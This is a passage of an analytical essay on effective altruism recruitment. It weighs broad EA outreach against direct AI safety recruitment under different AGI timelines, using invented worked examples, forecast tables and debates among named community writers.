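The answer may also depend on when one counts recruits. Suppose an organiser has time to teach one course this term. A course on EA would attract 20 people, seven of whom would decide that AI is the top priority, which is close to the share among EA members. A course on AI safety would attract 12, all already worried about AI. The AI course looks better at the end of term. But if four of the seven later work in AI safety and only three of the 12 do, the EA course has done more for AI safety, and the 13 students who didn't prioritise AI may also be doing something useful. These numbers are invented,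 and slightly different ones would favour the AI course.

Nick Laing, commenting on Zabel's memo, expected the first result. He thought that warnings of extinction would persuade many people but lead very few to devote their lives to the problem, because lasting movements have a deep philosophy behind them. He had no data either. He suggested that someone start a group against existential risk, without taking people from EA, and see what happened.

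Other comments supported Zabel's view. One commenter, Vanessa, had made AI risk her life's work although she was not a longtermist and was unsure whether she was an effective altruist. She was willing to recruit talented people who found the mathematics interesting, even if they did not care about AI risk. David Nash thought even "existential risk" was too broad a label, because more people, especially senior professionals, are interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in a category that contains both. If he is right, the best alternative to recruiting for EA is to recruit for one field at a time.

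MacAskill told Alexander that in early tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, educated members of the public responded about equally well to "longtermism" and "existential risk". "Global catastrophic risk" did better than "existential risk". When the researchers asked how much the government should prepare for about ten different dangers, AI came last.

In November 2024 Rethink Priorities observed that the debate over framing had gone on almost entirely without data, and published more studies. Longtermism was now consistently less popular than the alternatives. People quite liked "global catastrophic risk reduction", and generally preferred specific causes such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness to EA or longtermism. These results support Nash more than anyone else, but they are weak evidence about recruitment, because liking a phrase in a survey is very different from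 changing careers, and recruiters are not trying to reach the general public. The studies give a good reason to leave the word "longtermism" out of a first conversation, but they do not show that direct recruitment brings in more workers.

### Changing the message without dropping causes

An organiser can change the message of a course without dropping causes, for example by opening with Nanda's two probabilities and keeping the weeks on poverty and animals. Nanda's post was about messages, but several commenters thought it dropped causes as well. He had written as if the point of EA were to get people to work on AI or biology. The commenters objected that this misdescribed the movement, was unfair to members who disagreed, and would make EA worse at working out which causes matter most.

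Nanda accepted much of this. He said that the people who write introductions to EA already mostly want more recruits for AI and biosecurity, and that he was telling them how to recruit better. He was happy for them to mention global health and animal welfare and say where to find people working on them, as long as the downside was small.

Nanda's critics also made a point that is harder to answer. The pitch is that extinction is a huge problem and few people work on it, but an animal advocate can say the same of factory farming. When Nanda asked what argument would persuade such an advocate to switch, one commenter replied that perhaps some of them shouldn't. To show that they should, a recruiter would have to compare the two causes, and the pitch is short because it omits that comparison.

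Recruits who never learn to compare causes may also fail to notice when the best cause changes. Nanda raised this problem himself, noting that early effective altruists could have used a similar pitch to build a movement against global poverty that never took up existential risk. *We should say more than x risk is high* spells out such a pitch: effective charities do a great deal of good, so giving to them is an enormous opportunity, and therefore nothing else needs explaining. If EA had recruited this way in the early 2010s, it might have taken much longer to turn to AI.

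MacAskill's version of the objection is that movements should promote their goals rather than their current means. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which is worse for animals, because nobody told them the goal was to help animals. Similarly, people who join only because extinction seems near may leave if AI progress slows.

Nanda thought the danger was worth accepting, and said he would still teach cause-neutrality after the introduction. Zabel thought the arrival of powerful technology soon would probably remain plausible enough to justify a strong focus on existential risk. Neither reply removes the problem, but it matters less for some recruits than for others. A commenter on *We should say more than x risk is high* suggested giving the short pitch to mid-career professionals with useful skills, and the full route through EA to students who may one day help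 set the movement's priorities. An engineer who secures a data centre does the same good even if they can't compare that work with providing bednets, but a grantmaker who can't make the comparison may keep funding the wrong thing for years.

### Barnes's defence of longtermism

By late 2023 several organisations had switched from talking about longtermism to talking about *global catastrophic risks*, disasters that could kill a large part of humanity but would not necessarily end it. Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy, for example, had changed its name to reflect the shift. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, expected the shift to attract more donors and workers but was mildly against it.

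His first concern was that the new label hides distinctions that longtermists care about. If humanity can recover from a disaster that kills 99% of people, whether the last 1% survive makes an enormous difference to how many people will ever live. Longtermists may also want to improve the future, not just ensure that humanity survives. Barnes gave the example of a world that avoids every catastrophe but achieves only 1% of its potential. Raising that to 99% would be worth far more than saving the world was, but a movement against catastrophes has no reason to work on it.

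He also doubted that preventing catastrophes is the best way to help those alive today, and guessed, without calculating it, that work on farmed animals would do more. If longtermism turned out to be false, people who had learned to choose causes impartially would move to the cause that does the most good in the present, while people who had joined to prevent catastrophes would keep working on that.

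Barnes suspected that the change was mostly public relations, and several people denied it. Vanessa, who had also commented on Zabel's memo, answered that she and others worked on catastrophic risks without being longtermists, so the new label described them better. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, said his organisation wanted a category for donors who gave to the same projects for different reasons. Zabel replied that she had drafted her memo in 2022 and that her AI timelines had since shortened. Ian David Moss disputed Barnes's guess about the present, saying that in his organisation's rough calculations, preventing catastrophes was hard to beat even over ten years, although it had not yet compared this with work on animals.

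The new label fixes one fault in the original pitch. Arepo, another commenter, noticed that Nanda, Alexander and Zabel all appealed to the fear that "you and everyone you know" will die, while many people in the field concentrate on disasters that nobody survives. A listener who fears for their family has just as much reason to prevent a nuclear war that kills 90% of people. Nanda was content if his pitch led people to prevent pandemics that would kill billions without ending civilisation. A recruiter who agrees with him can use the personal message honestly, but will also have to welcome work on nuclear war and on pandemics that civilisation would survive. A recruiter who wants people to work only on extinction risk has to explain why extinction is so much worse, which requires the philosophy that Nanda wanted to leave out.

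### How far to go

In 2025 MacAskill wrote that Zabel's advice may have been good when she gave it, but that the shift she urged had since gone too far. He blamed the collapse of FTX, which made people want to distance themselves from EA, and the surge of interest in AI. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes the same shift from the inside, as a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Zabel replied that she agreed the shift had gone too far, and added that many of those who had gone quiet about EA still held its values and were pursuing its goals.

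MacAskill gave no count of recruits by either route, so his claim rests on judgement, as Zabel's did. The two claims are compatible, because the argument for direct recruitment depends on how much another hour of recruiting would add by each route, and that can change as people act on the argument. In 2022 most of the recruiting Zabel knew of went through EA, and hardly anyone had tried recruiting directly. By 2025 AI safety had its own institutions and a much stronger supply of new people, so another hour there could well have added less than in 2022. A recruiter could therefore have followed Zabel in 2022 and MacAskill in 2025 without changing their mind about how dangerous AI is.

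## How short timelines change the value of a recruit

Most people who join a group today will need some time before they can do useful work on AI risk. *Recruitment lag* is the time between first contact with a person and that person's first useful work. If AGI arrives sooner than that, the recruit will be too late to help make its arrival safe.

In October 2025, MacAskill assumed that the median student group member was 20. He thought almost all members needed three years before they contributed meaningfully to AI safety, so they would start in 2028 at best. On his median forecast, they would then have a few years to work before AGI. If AGI came sooner, they would have almost no time, and he thought extra technical researchers were needed most in those cases. On the same timetable, a student who joins in October 2026 would start in late 2029.

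MacAskill therefore thought that the replacement of campus EA groups with AI safety groups had probably gone too far, partly because students arrive too late for the shortest timelines, even though people often give short timelines as a reason for the switch. Students may have more to offer on problems that stay important if AGI takes longer. He did not think the argument was conclusive yet, but he expected it to get stronger over the next couple of years. The best reply he had heard was that interest in AI safety was booming, and that a campus with only an EA group would miss the boom.

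The lag is longer if the group doesn't exist yet. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, imagined someone starting a local AI safety group. The organiser spends two years developing good activities and two more expanding them, then runs the group for five years. Members take five years to become capable researchers and spend another five doing research, so the whole process lasts 19 years. Leong concluded that the deadline for building a movement might arrive long before the deadline for research, and encouraged people running general EA groups to find a competent successor and move to AI safety groups.

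The group needs nineteen years to achieve everything it can, but the recruitment lag is much shorter. Someone who joined in the first year could be doing research in the sixth. Justis, a commenter, also doubted that members would need five years to become useful, because many of the best safety researchers seemed to have done so almost immediately or after about a year. But the best researchers are probably quicker than most, and some had relevant skills before they started. A one-year lag is plausible for a strong mathematician but much less so for a typical second-year student.

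### When growth beats direct work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published almost eight years before Leong's post, Toby Ord (2014) considered how the value of work depends on when it is done. He argued that people are *nearsighted*, meaning that they can tell less about a danger the further away it is. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. This is a reason to leave research on specific risks until later.

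Other work is better done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should change course before it has gone far, a person who learns a skill can use it for the rest of a career, and some research has to be done in stages. Recruiting early also helps because new members can recruit others. Ord thought an extra hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that growth slows once a movement has reached the people most likely to be interested, and that growing too fast could change its values or cause it to collapse.

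Ord guessed that research on a specific risk in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much then as later. He therefore recommended putting more effort into growth and direction over the following decade, and more into specific risks in the decades after that. He relied on a survey in which the experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, about 25 to 35 years away.

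That decade ended in 2024. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives his own median as 2038 for *transformative AI*, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The survey used a different threshold, but the dates are close. The biggest change is that 12 years have passed. Under his 2014 plan, some of the effort that went into growth should now be moving to research.

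Ord still defends slow projects. He thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would have had without that risk. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain their best about half the time after they account for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

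Recruits lose more value than books do under this reasoning. Ord's calculation assumes that a book has its full effect if it comes out in time. A recruit who becomes useful a year before AGI contributes only a year of work, so a recruit's value also depends on how much time is left before AGI once they become useful.

### Ten workers soon or twenty later

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two recruitment programmes cost the same. A focused programme produces 10 AI safety workers after one year. A broad programme attracts more people, but they need time to compare causes and train, so it produces 20 workers after four years. If AGI arrives after *T* years, the focused programme will have produced 10(*T* − 1) worker-years and the broad programme 20(*T* − 4), or zero if the result is negative.

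| AGI arrives after | Focused programme (worker-years) | Broad programme (worker-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 20 | 0 |
| 7 years | 60 | 60 |
| 15 years | 140 | 220 |

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a recruiter has to weight each result by its probability and add them up. Under a *longer forecast*, with probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40% on AGI after 3, 7 and 15 years, the focused programme has an expected value of 80 worker-years and the broad programme 106. Under a *shorter forecast* of 60%, 30% and 10%, the focused programme has the higher expected value, with 44 worker-years to the broad programme's 40.

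Under the longer forecast, the broad programme is worth about a third more than the AI-focused one because it gains so much if AGI takes 15 years. A recruiter who planned only for the median, seven years, would value the two programmes equally.

The answer also depends on how long each programme takes to produce workers and how many it produces. If the focused programme produces *a* workers after *s* years and the broad one produces a larger number, *b*, after *l* years, they break even at *T* = (*bl* − *as*) ÷ (*b* − *a*). The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its last two columns give the expected worker-years from the focused and broad programmes, respectively.

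| Change to the example | Break-even | Longer forecast | Shorter forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 years | 80 and 106 | 44 and 40 |
| Broad recruits take 3 years | 5 years | 80 and 120 | 44 and 48 |
| Broad recruits take 6 years | 11 years | 80 and 78 | 44 and 24 |
| Broad programme produces 15 workers | 10 years | 80 and 79.5 | 44 and 30 |
| Broad programme produces 30 workers | 5.5 years | 80 and 159 | 44 and 60 |
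| Focused recruits take 3 years | 5 years | 60 and 106 | 24 and 40 |

A one-year difference in lag can reverse the result on the shorter forecast. If the broad programme produces no more AI safety workers than the focused one, it never catches up, however long AGI takes. Someone who prefers it would then need a reason the example leaves out, such as its other members' work in global health or animal welfare.

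For student groups, the most important change is to the focused programme's lag. One year suits a programme for people who already have most of the skills, but MacAskill's figure for students who want to work on AI safety is three years. Much of that time is probably spent finishing a degree and learning to do research. Students from an EA group have to do that too, so they may be only slightly slower than students from an AI safety group. If the focused group's recruits take three years and the broad group's take four, the broad group is ahead on both forecasts, provided it produces twice as many workers.

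The example assumes that recruits keep working until AGI arrives, whereas Leong's example allowed five years of research per person. With that limit, the broad programme still leads on the longer forecast, by 58 to 41, and the focused programme still leads on the shorter one, by 32 to 28.

If both programmes recruit every year until AGI arrives, the break-even point moves from seven years to almost 11. Each new group of recruits has less time than the one before, and the last few groups from the broad programme finish training too late. An organiser may still do better to start with the broad programme. If AGI is 15 years away, the best plan is to run it for about eight years and then switch to the focused one. But an organiser who doesn't know when AGI will arrive won't know when to switch.

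### When there is no time to recruit

Abby Hoskin, replying to Leong, asked whether people worried about short timelines should be moving out of community building and into research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Thomas Woodside expected recruiting undergraduates "to not matter at all" if AGI was five years away, and thought the best time to recruit them had probably passed even if it was ten years away. He made an exception for tech executives, policymakers and established machine-learning researchers, who can be useful much sooner.

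Suppose the money spent on either invented programme could instead persuade five experienced engineers to move to AI safety immediately. They would do 5*T* worker-years before AGI. If AGI came after one year, they would have done five worker-years, and recruits from the two programmes would have done none. The focused programme would overtake the engineers after two years if its recruits had a one-year lag, but only after six if they were students with a three-year lag. On very short timelines, the main alternative to a broad student group is therefore hiring people who can already do the work.

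Leong agreed that he would favour moving people into direct work if he were more confident that timelines were short. At the time, he put the chance of short timelines between 25% and 70%. He also thought that most of humanity's chance of survival might lie in longer timelines, so it could be a mistake to plan mainly for short ones. He later added a note to his post accepting that the deadline for movement building may already have passed, and saying that he wrote mainly for people who expect AGI later.

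Hoskin's suggestion would still be wrong for a good enough recruiter. Suppose an organiser gives up one year of safety research to recruit workers who become useful after three years. On the shorter forecast, there is a 60% chance that every recruit will be too late, a 30% chance that each works for four years before AGI, and a 10% chance that each works for 12, which averages 2.4 years per recruit. Recruiting therefore produces more work than the organiser's own research if it brings in more than one useful person for every 2.4 years of the organiser's time.

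This average covers very different outcomes and assumes that the organiser and the recruits are equally good. A year of an experienced researcher's work may be worth several of a beginner's, and may be worth more now than later. But the average still shows that a high chance of AGI within three years rules out recruiting students only if the organiser also can't recruit many useful people or has something unusually valuable to do instead.

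Several replies to Leong suggested quicker ways to recruit. Justis proposed finding mathematics competition finalists and teaching them only what they needed to start, if safety teams were willing to take them. Aaron Scher pointed to a competition for AI safety arguments, which Woodside was already helping to run. Scher thought it could reach people at graduate level and above, which could still be useful in the last five years before AGI. If a sudden advance in AI caused a panic, good arguments prepared in advance could help direct people towards useful responses. Scher doubted that EA organisers could easily move to this work, because it needs different knowledge and reaches different people, and he recommended that they first spend at least 20 hours learning about AI safety.

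Konstantin Pilz suggested encouraging effective altruists in other areas to move to AI safety or governance. People who already have relevant skills could do this faster than new recruits, so a movement that recruited broadly in the past may be able to respond quickly now. This quick response would be a benefit of earlier recruitment, though, and would not show that the movement should still recruit broadly.

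### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. Ord's *Broad Timelines* collects several forecasts, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely quickly. Erdil co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI and is well known for defending longer timelines. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave another forecast in reply to Ord.

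Two other forecasts come from groups. On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters had answered the question about "weakly general AI" by July 2026, and about 1,900 had answered the one about the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts from experts and from *superforecasters*, people with very good records at predicting events. It uses a demanding definition, under which AI has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

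| Forecaster | What they forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | About 2031 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
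| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional | 2050 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and would be later without that assumption. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before then. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. Ord repeated his view that transformative AI was likely a decade away in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2026.

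For recruitment, the date that matters is when a recruit can no longer help. AI that automates research could bring that date about before AI can do every office job. But it could also leave human researchers with useful work for some time, especially if they are directing AI systems. The dates in the table refer to different milestones, so a recruiter can't simply average them.

The meaning of "short" has also changed. Toner recalled that people with short timelines used to expect very advanced AI perhaps within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within 30. By that standard, Ord's 2038 is a short timeline. He reproduces a chart in which, over five years, the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five. An organiser who started a group early in that period could reasonably have thought there was time for Leong's 19-year plan.

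Individual forecasters are also very uncertain. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI early, but the middle 80% of his forecast runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's runs from three to 100 years away. Ord thinks most people should have forecasts this broad, because well-informed experts disagree and any of them could be right. He compares a government that plans only for its preferred date to a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

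Surprisingly, the broad programme comes out ahead in the example under Kokotajlo's forecast. By Ord's calculation, Kokotajlo gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Suppose that these mean AGI after about 1, 4, 8 and 15 years. With the original lags and yields, the focused programme would be expected to produce 53 worker-years and the broad programme 63. The broad programme has a 63% chance of producing nothing, but it makes up for this by producing so much in the 24% of cases in which AGI comes late. If it produced 15 workers instead of 20, the focused programme would be ahead.

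### Some years of work count for more

A year of work does more good in scenarios where it has more *leverage*, meaning that it changes the outcome more. If it does ten times as much good when AGI is near, a small chance of short timelines can matter more than a large chance of long ones.

Greenblatt thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines because fewer people are working on AI safety now than will be later, and because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. He also thinks short timelines are more dangerous, and that most work has more effect where the danger is greater. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AGI comes later, and thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well in practice. According to Wiblin, Ord agrees that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but still recommends a balanced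 portfolio.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes part of this argument. Its authors, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, call it a rough research note. They consider three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They separate the good that people can do in each case into two kinds:

- **Takeover impact** comes from making an AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in the probability of takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one.
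- **Trajectory impact** comes from making the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing people from using AI to stage a coup. It equals the improvement in the future multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover.

The value of solving one problem depends on whether others are solved too. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then controls the world, and a plan for good government after AGI achieves nothing if AI systems take over first. MacAskill and Taylor think people who favour short timelines pay too little attention to this. These people need to consider both when they can reduce the risk most and how good the future would be if they succeeded.

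Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be by multiplying four probabilities: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding serious mistakes when those people think about their values or try to cooperate with others. Taylor's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill's were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, mainly because he was more pessimistic about values.

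Taylor and MacAskill therefore both thought that preventing a takeover would be worth most in 2035. In their view, 2027 is worse mainly because AI would improve so fast that a few people could seize power. They think 2045 is worse mainly because China would be more likely to lead, and extreme concentration of power would be more likely there. On these figures, someone should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the probability of takeover by at least 29% (Taylor) or 54% (MacAskill) more than in 2035. For example, someone who could reduce it by one percentage point in 2035 would need to reduce it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in 2027.

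They thought experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately might well meet this condition. There would be little time to train anyone else before 2027, so skilled people would be the main shortage. Donors would probably do better to focus on dates nearer 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well, and by then donors might be able to fund safety research done by AI systems under human control. MacAskill and Taylor consider high-school and college outreach much less valuable if the date is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045.

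For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour dates more than ten years away. They expect the risk of takeover to be lower then, because people will have had longer to work on it and AI will probably improve more gradually once it can do its own research. They are unsure whether people would also be better at improving the future. There would be more time to understand the problems, but governments might have taken over AI development or China might be ahead, and either would leave today's AI safety researchers with less influence.

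The appendix figures can serve as weights in the recruitment example if the example's 3, 7 and 15 years roughly correspond to 2027, 2035 and 2045. The next table sets the seven-year weight to 1 and scales the others proportionally. Each pair lists the focused programme first and the broad programme second.

| Weights | Longer forecast | Shorter forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 and 106 | 44 and 40 |
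| Taylor's | 52 and 64 | 35 and 29 |
| MacAskill's | 57 and 74 | 35 and 32 |

The weights do not change which programme is ahead on either forecast, but they are fragile. The authors said that on another day they could easily have estimated that the future was best on short timelines. A smaller problem is that Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, though this does not change the order.

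The table also assumes that a year of work reduces the risk by the same amount in every scenario, which leaves out half of takeover impact. Greenblatt would reject that assumption. The two programmes are equal if AGI arrives in seven years, so the comparison depends on the three-year and 15-year timelines. On the longer forecast, using Taylor's weights, the focused programme would catch up if a year of work reduced the risk about 3.6 times as much on the three-year timeline as on the 15-year one. Using MacAskill's weights, it would have to reduce the risk about 5.2 times as much.

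A difference that large is possible. The EA community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to Forethought. If the AI safety field grew at the same rate, it would be three to 15 times as large after 15 years as after three. If each doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk, one more worker would make between a third and a fifteenth as much difference. That would reverse the result at 25% growth but not at 10%. But some of the broad programme's recruits would start while the field was still small, and later workers should have a better idea of what to work on, as Ord pointed out in 2014.

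Someone can have short timelines and still favor recruiting. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, but has called longtermist community building "pretty underdone". He particularly wanted more retreats, because they make the problems feel real and prompt people to act, and because he thinks flexible people who are determined to do good are very useful. He was less sure about recruiting undergraduates and high-school students. A retreat can bring in someone who already has the skills and is ready to change jobs, which could cut the time before they do useful work from years to months.

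## Whether high extinction risk makes other causes less valuable

Someone who thinks AI could soon kill everyone may wonder why EA still recruits people to work on malaria or factory farming. This doubt could rest on either of two claims. The first is that AI *undercuts* other causes, so that work on them achieves much less than it seems to. The second is that AI *outweighs* them, so that work on them achieves as much as ever but work on AI achieves far more.

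Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author at Rethink Priorities examined the first claim in *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025). They had often heard it at an EA conference in the Bay Area from people who had begun to doubt their own work on other causes. Some potential funders had similar doubts. They concluded that AI reduces the value of some projects much more than others, so it isn't a reason to dismiss a whole cause.

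### "AI will solve it"

The optimistic argument assumes that people will build a *superintelligent* AI, one far more capable than any human, and that it will be aligned. It would then eradicate malaria and end factory farming, so today's slower efforts would be pointless. Clatterbuck and her co-author reply that even if this happened in five years, the good done in those five years would still count. They also ask how AI would do this, since a lack of intelligence is often not the obstacle. Scientists have already invented very effective treatments for HIV, but political changes in the US removed the money and infrastructure that delivered them. Clatterbuck and her co-author cite an estimate that these cuts will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030.

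They think AI is most likely to take over a project if success depends mainly on invention and nobody is working against it. Malaria fits fairly well, since "there is no Big Malaria" trying to make the disease more resistant to drugs. Factory farming fits less well because meat companies would have AI too. AI might make cultured meat, which is grown from cells, much cheaper than chicken, but it might also make factory farms more profitable. Even an aligned AI might not object to factory farming, because the people it was aligned with might want cheap meat.

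The authors expected cultured meat factories to take years to build. A commenter replied that a rich economy with advanced AI could build many at once, perhaps within a couple of years. Clatterbuck agreed that construction was not the main obstacle and was more worried about social and legal barriers to switching to cultured meat. If she is right, AI is more likely to replace research on meat substitutes than campaigns to change laws and attitudes.

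A weaker objection in the paper is that the same reasoning shows that "AI will solve AI", which would make AI safety work pointless too. But that reasoning assumes an aligned AI, and somebody has to align it first. The objection therefore only works against AI projects that could wait until afterwards.

### "We will all be dead"

The pessimistic argument is that nothing else will matter if AI kills everyone. Clatterbuck and her co-author compare this with nuclear war, which would also wipe out most of what people achieve today, though hardly anyone thinks all other work should stop until that danger has passed. They cite Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI, and call this a difference in degree. But a hundredfold difference could easily change someone's priorities. Their stronger point is that at a 10% risk, work on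 health and animals keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases.

A higher risk of extinction lowers a project's expected value only by making its later benefits less likely. Suppose a project does 5 units of good a year for 20 years, and an extinction catastrophe may happen at the end of year 10. The project does the first 50 units of good in either case, but does the other 50 only if humanity survives. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *E* is the good done before it and *L* is the good due afterwards, the expected value is *E* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

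| Project | No risk | 30% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, all this year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 units a year for 20 years | 100 | 85 | 55 |
| 100 units, all after year 10 | 100 | 70 | 10 |

A high risk of extinction counts heavily against slow projects, such as building an institution that will have no effect for 15 years, but not against quick ones. A commenter on Clatterbuck's paper made this point about bednets, which last only about three years, and thought AI should not affect anyone's willingness to pay for them unless it would transform the world within about four years.

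That is right about how long the nets work, but most of the benefit of saving a child comes later. If the child would otherwise live for another 60 years, a catastrophe after ten years would take away 50 of them. The expected gain falls from 60 years of life to 45 at a 30% risk of that catastrophe, and to 15 at a 90% risk. Hens benefit sooner. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly assumed that a hen spared from a cage has a better life for two years. Relieving pain this year, in people or in animals, is worth just as much if a catastrophe comes after ten years.

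Very high extinction risk can strengthen the case for projects that produce results quickly. In a discussion of *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, one writer considered a donor at least 99% sure that AI will cause extinction. This donor could fund alignment research, campaign for a global moratorium on AI development, or accept death and give to charities that help people today, which "now look pretty good" because there would be no long-term future to improve.

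AI safety work becomes more valuable when the risk is higher, because there is more to prevent. If an extra worker removes the same share of the risk at 90% as at 30%, that worker does three times as much good. The value of the steady project in the table falls from 85 to 55 over the same range, so AI safety becomes about 4.6 times as valuable relative to it. But people who put the risk at 90% often do so because they think alignment is extremely hard. If the extra worker removes only a fifth as large a share at 90%, AI safety is slightly less valuable relative to the steady project than it was at 30%.

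A high risk of extinction does not by itself make AI safety the top priority. That also depends on how much an extra person can reduce the risk, which is the most uncertain number in the calculation of expected lives saved.

### "Wait until the dust settles"

A third argument is that AI may change economies, governments and values so much that today's plans become obsolete, and that people working on other causes should therefore save their money, keep their options open and start again afterwards. This argument does not depend on AI turning out very well or very badly.

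Clatterbuck and her co-author answer that people nearly always know more if they wait, but they still have to act at some point. Some knowledge will also remain useful. AI may change which campaigns help chickens most, but it probably won't change whether chickens are sentient or what makes them suffer. If nobody can tell whether AI will help or hinder a project, they add, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the present plan as the best option. But people often have some idea which is more likely, and then this last argument doesn't apply.

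Their best reply, particularly for recruitment, is that a cause loses skills and money when people stop working on it. If an animal advocacy group disbands until AI arrives, it may have nobody left who knows how to run a campaign when companies start using AI to redesign farms.

Organisations can also adapt their existing work instead of stopping it. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025) recommends that every cause include transformative AI in its plans, and says this does not mean everyone should work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving has funded some adaptation. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it expected to give $10–30 million to projects that help advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call was for research, policy and field-building, not for building new AI tools for particular diseases.

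A commenter on Clatterbuck's paper worried that people might make a few changes to their current work and decide it was still useful, instead of asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere. The commenter would be surprised if the best causes under short timelines were almost the same as under long ones. Clatterbuck and her co-author acknowledged the danger and said they had not worked out which causes remain important if timelines are short.

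### The premises behind all three

Clatterbuck and her co-author think the three arguments have the same structure:

1. The value of the future passes through the AI revolution as if through a bottleneck, and other causes have little independent effect on it.
2. If that is so, the only effective thing to do is to make the AI revolution go well.
3. The only effective way to do that is to work directly on AI safety.

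On one version of the argument, only direct work on AI safety is effective. The paper acknowledges that this version is too strong, since someone can think AI is the most important cause without thinking the others are useless.

They object to the first premise because it treats the arrival of advanced AI as a single event that ends in utopia or extinction. They expect many changes, spread over time and varying from place to place. Research on health systems in a poor country may be useless if AI transforms those systems next year, but very useful if that takes 20 years. They quote Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that by the end of the century nuclear weapons would probably have led to the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. His mistake is a reason not to plan only for the extremes, though it doesn't show that today's forecasts are wrong.

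The paper discusses the second premise together with the first, but its earlier point about near-term gains is a more direct objection to the second. Preventing a child's malaria this year does good before the period of high extinction risk arrives, however high that risk is.

They have two objections to the third premise. The first is that AI safety work may fail too. If AI is so unpredictable that plans for other causes are worthless, plans for AI safety may be worthless as well. Some safety work may even speed up AI development. The second is that work on other causes can help AI go well. Research on animal minds could influence the values that AI systems learn, and systems built to detect pandemics could help the world cooperate in an AI emergency. They do not claim that such work is the best way to influence AI, though its benefits are plausible. A recruiter whose only aim is to reduce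 AI risk would still want to compare it with direct work on AI.

### Undercut or outweighed

The first commenter on the paper agreed that much other work was about as valuable as before, but thought this was beside the point. The commenter saw the main argument for prioritising AI as "AI is a big deal so is way more important", an argument the paper had set aside.

Clatterbuck doubted that AI always outweighs other causes. She thought some large projects on factory farming or climate change could have huge effects, and that AI could make certain other work more important. For example, limiting sales of the ingredients for biological weapons may not achieve much while most would-be attackers don't know how to make the weapons. If they can learn how from AI, controlling the ingredients becomes much more valuable.

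The commenter is right about the limits of the paper, which describes comparing the overall effectiveness of whole causes as too big a task for it. The paper shows that one common reason for abandoning other causes is weak. A recruiter could accept all of this and still think that AI safety does ten times as much good as other causes.

Another commenter suggested the milder claim that transformative AI reduces the value of other causes by perhaps 50–90%. If work on factory farming kept 30% of its value, it would still be useful, but donors might have good reason to move a lot of money to AI. Clatterbuck agreed that AI could take "chunks" out of the value of many projects, but rejected applying a single discount to all of them, because AI may also worsen some problems, which would make work on them more valuable.

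If a project keeps only 30% of its value after accounting for extinction risk, achieving the same amount of good costs about 3.3 times as much. That could decide between two causes that had looked equally good. But errors in the original estimates may matter far more than this discount, since Lifland thought they could be as large as a hundredfold.

### Spreading effort between worldviews

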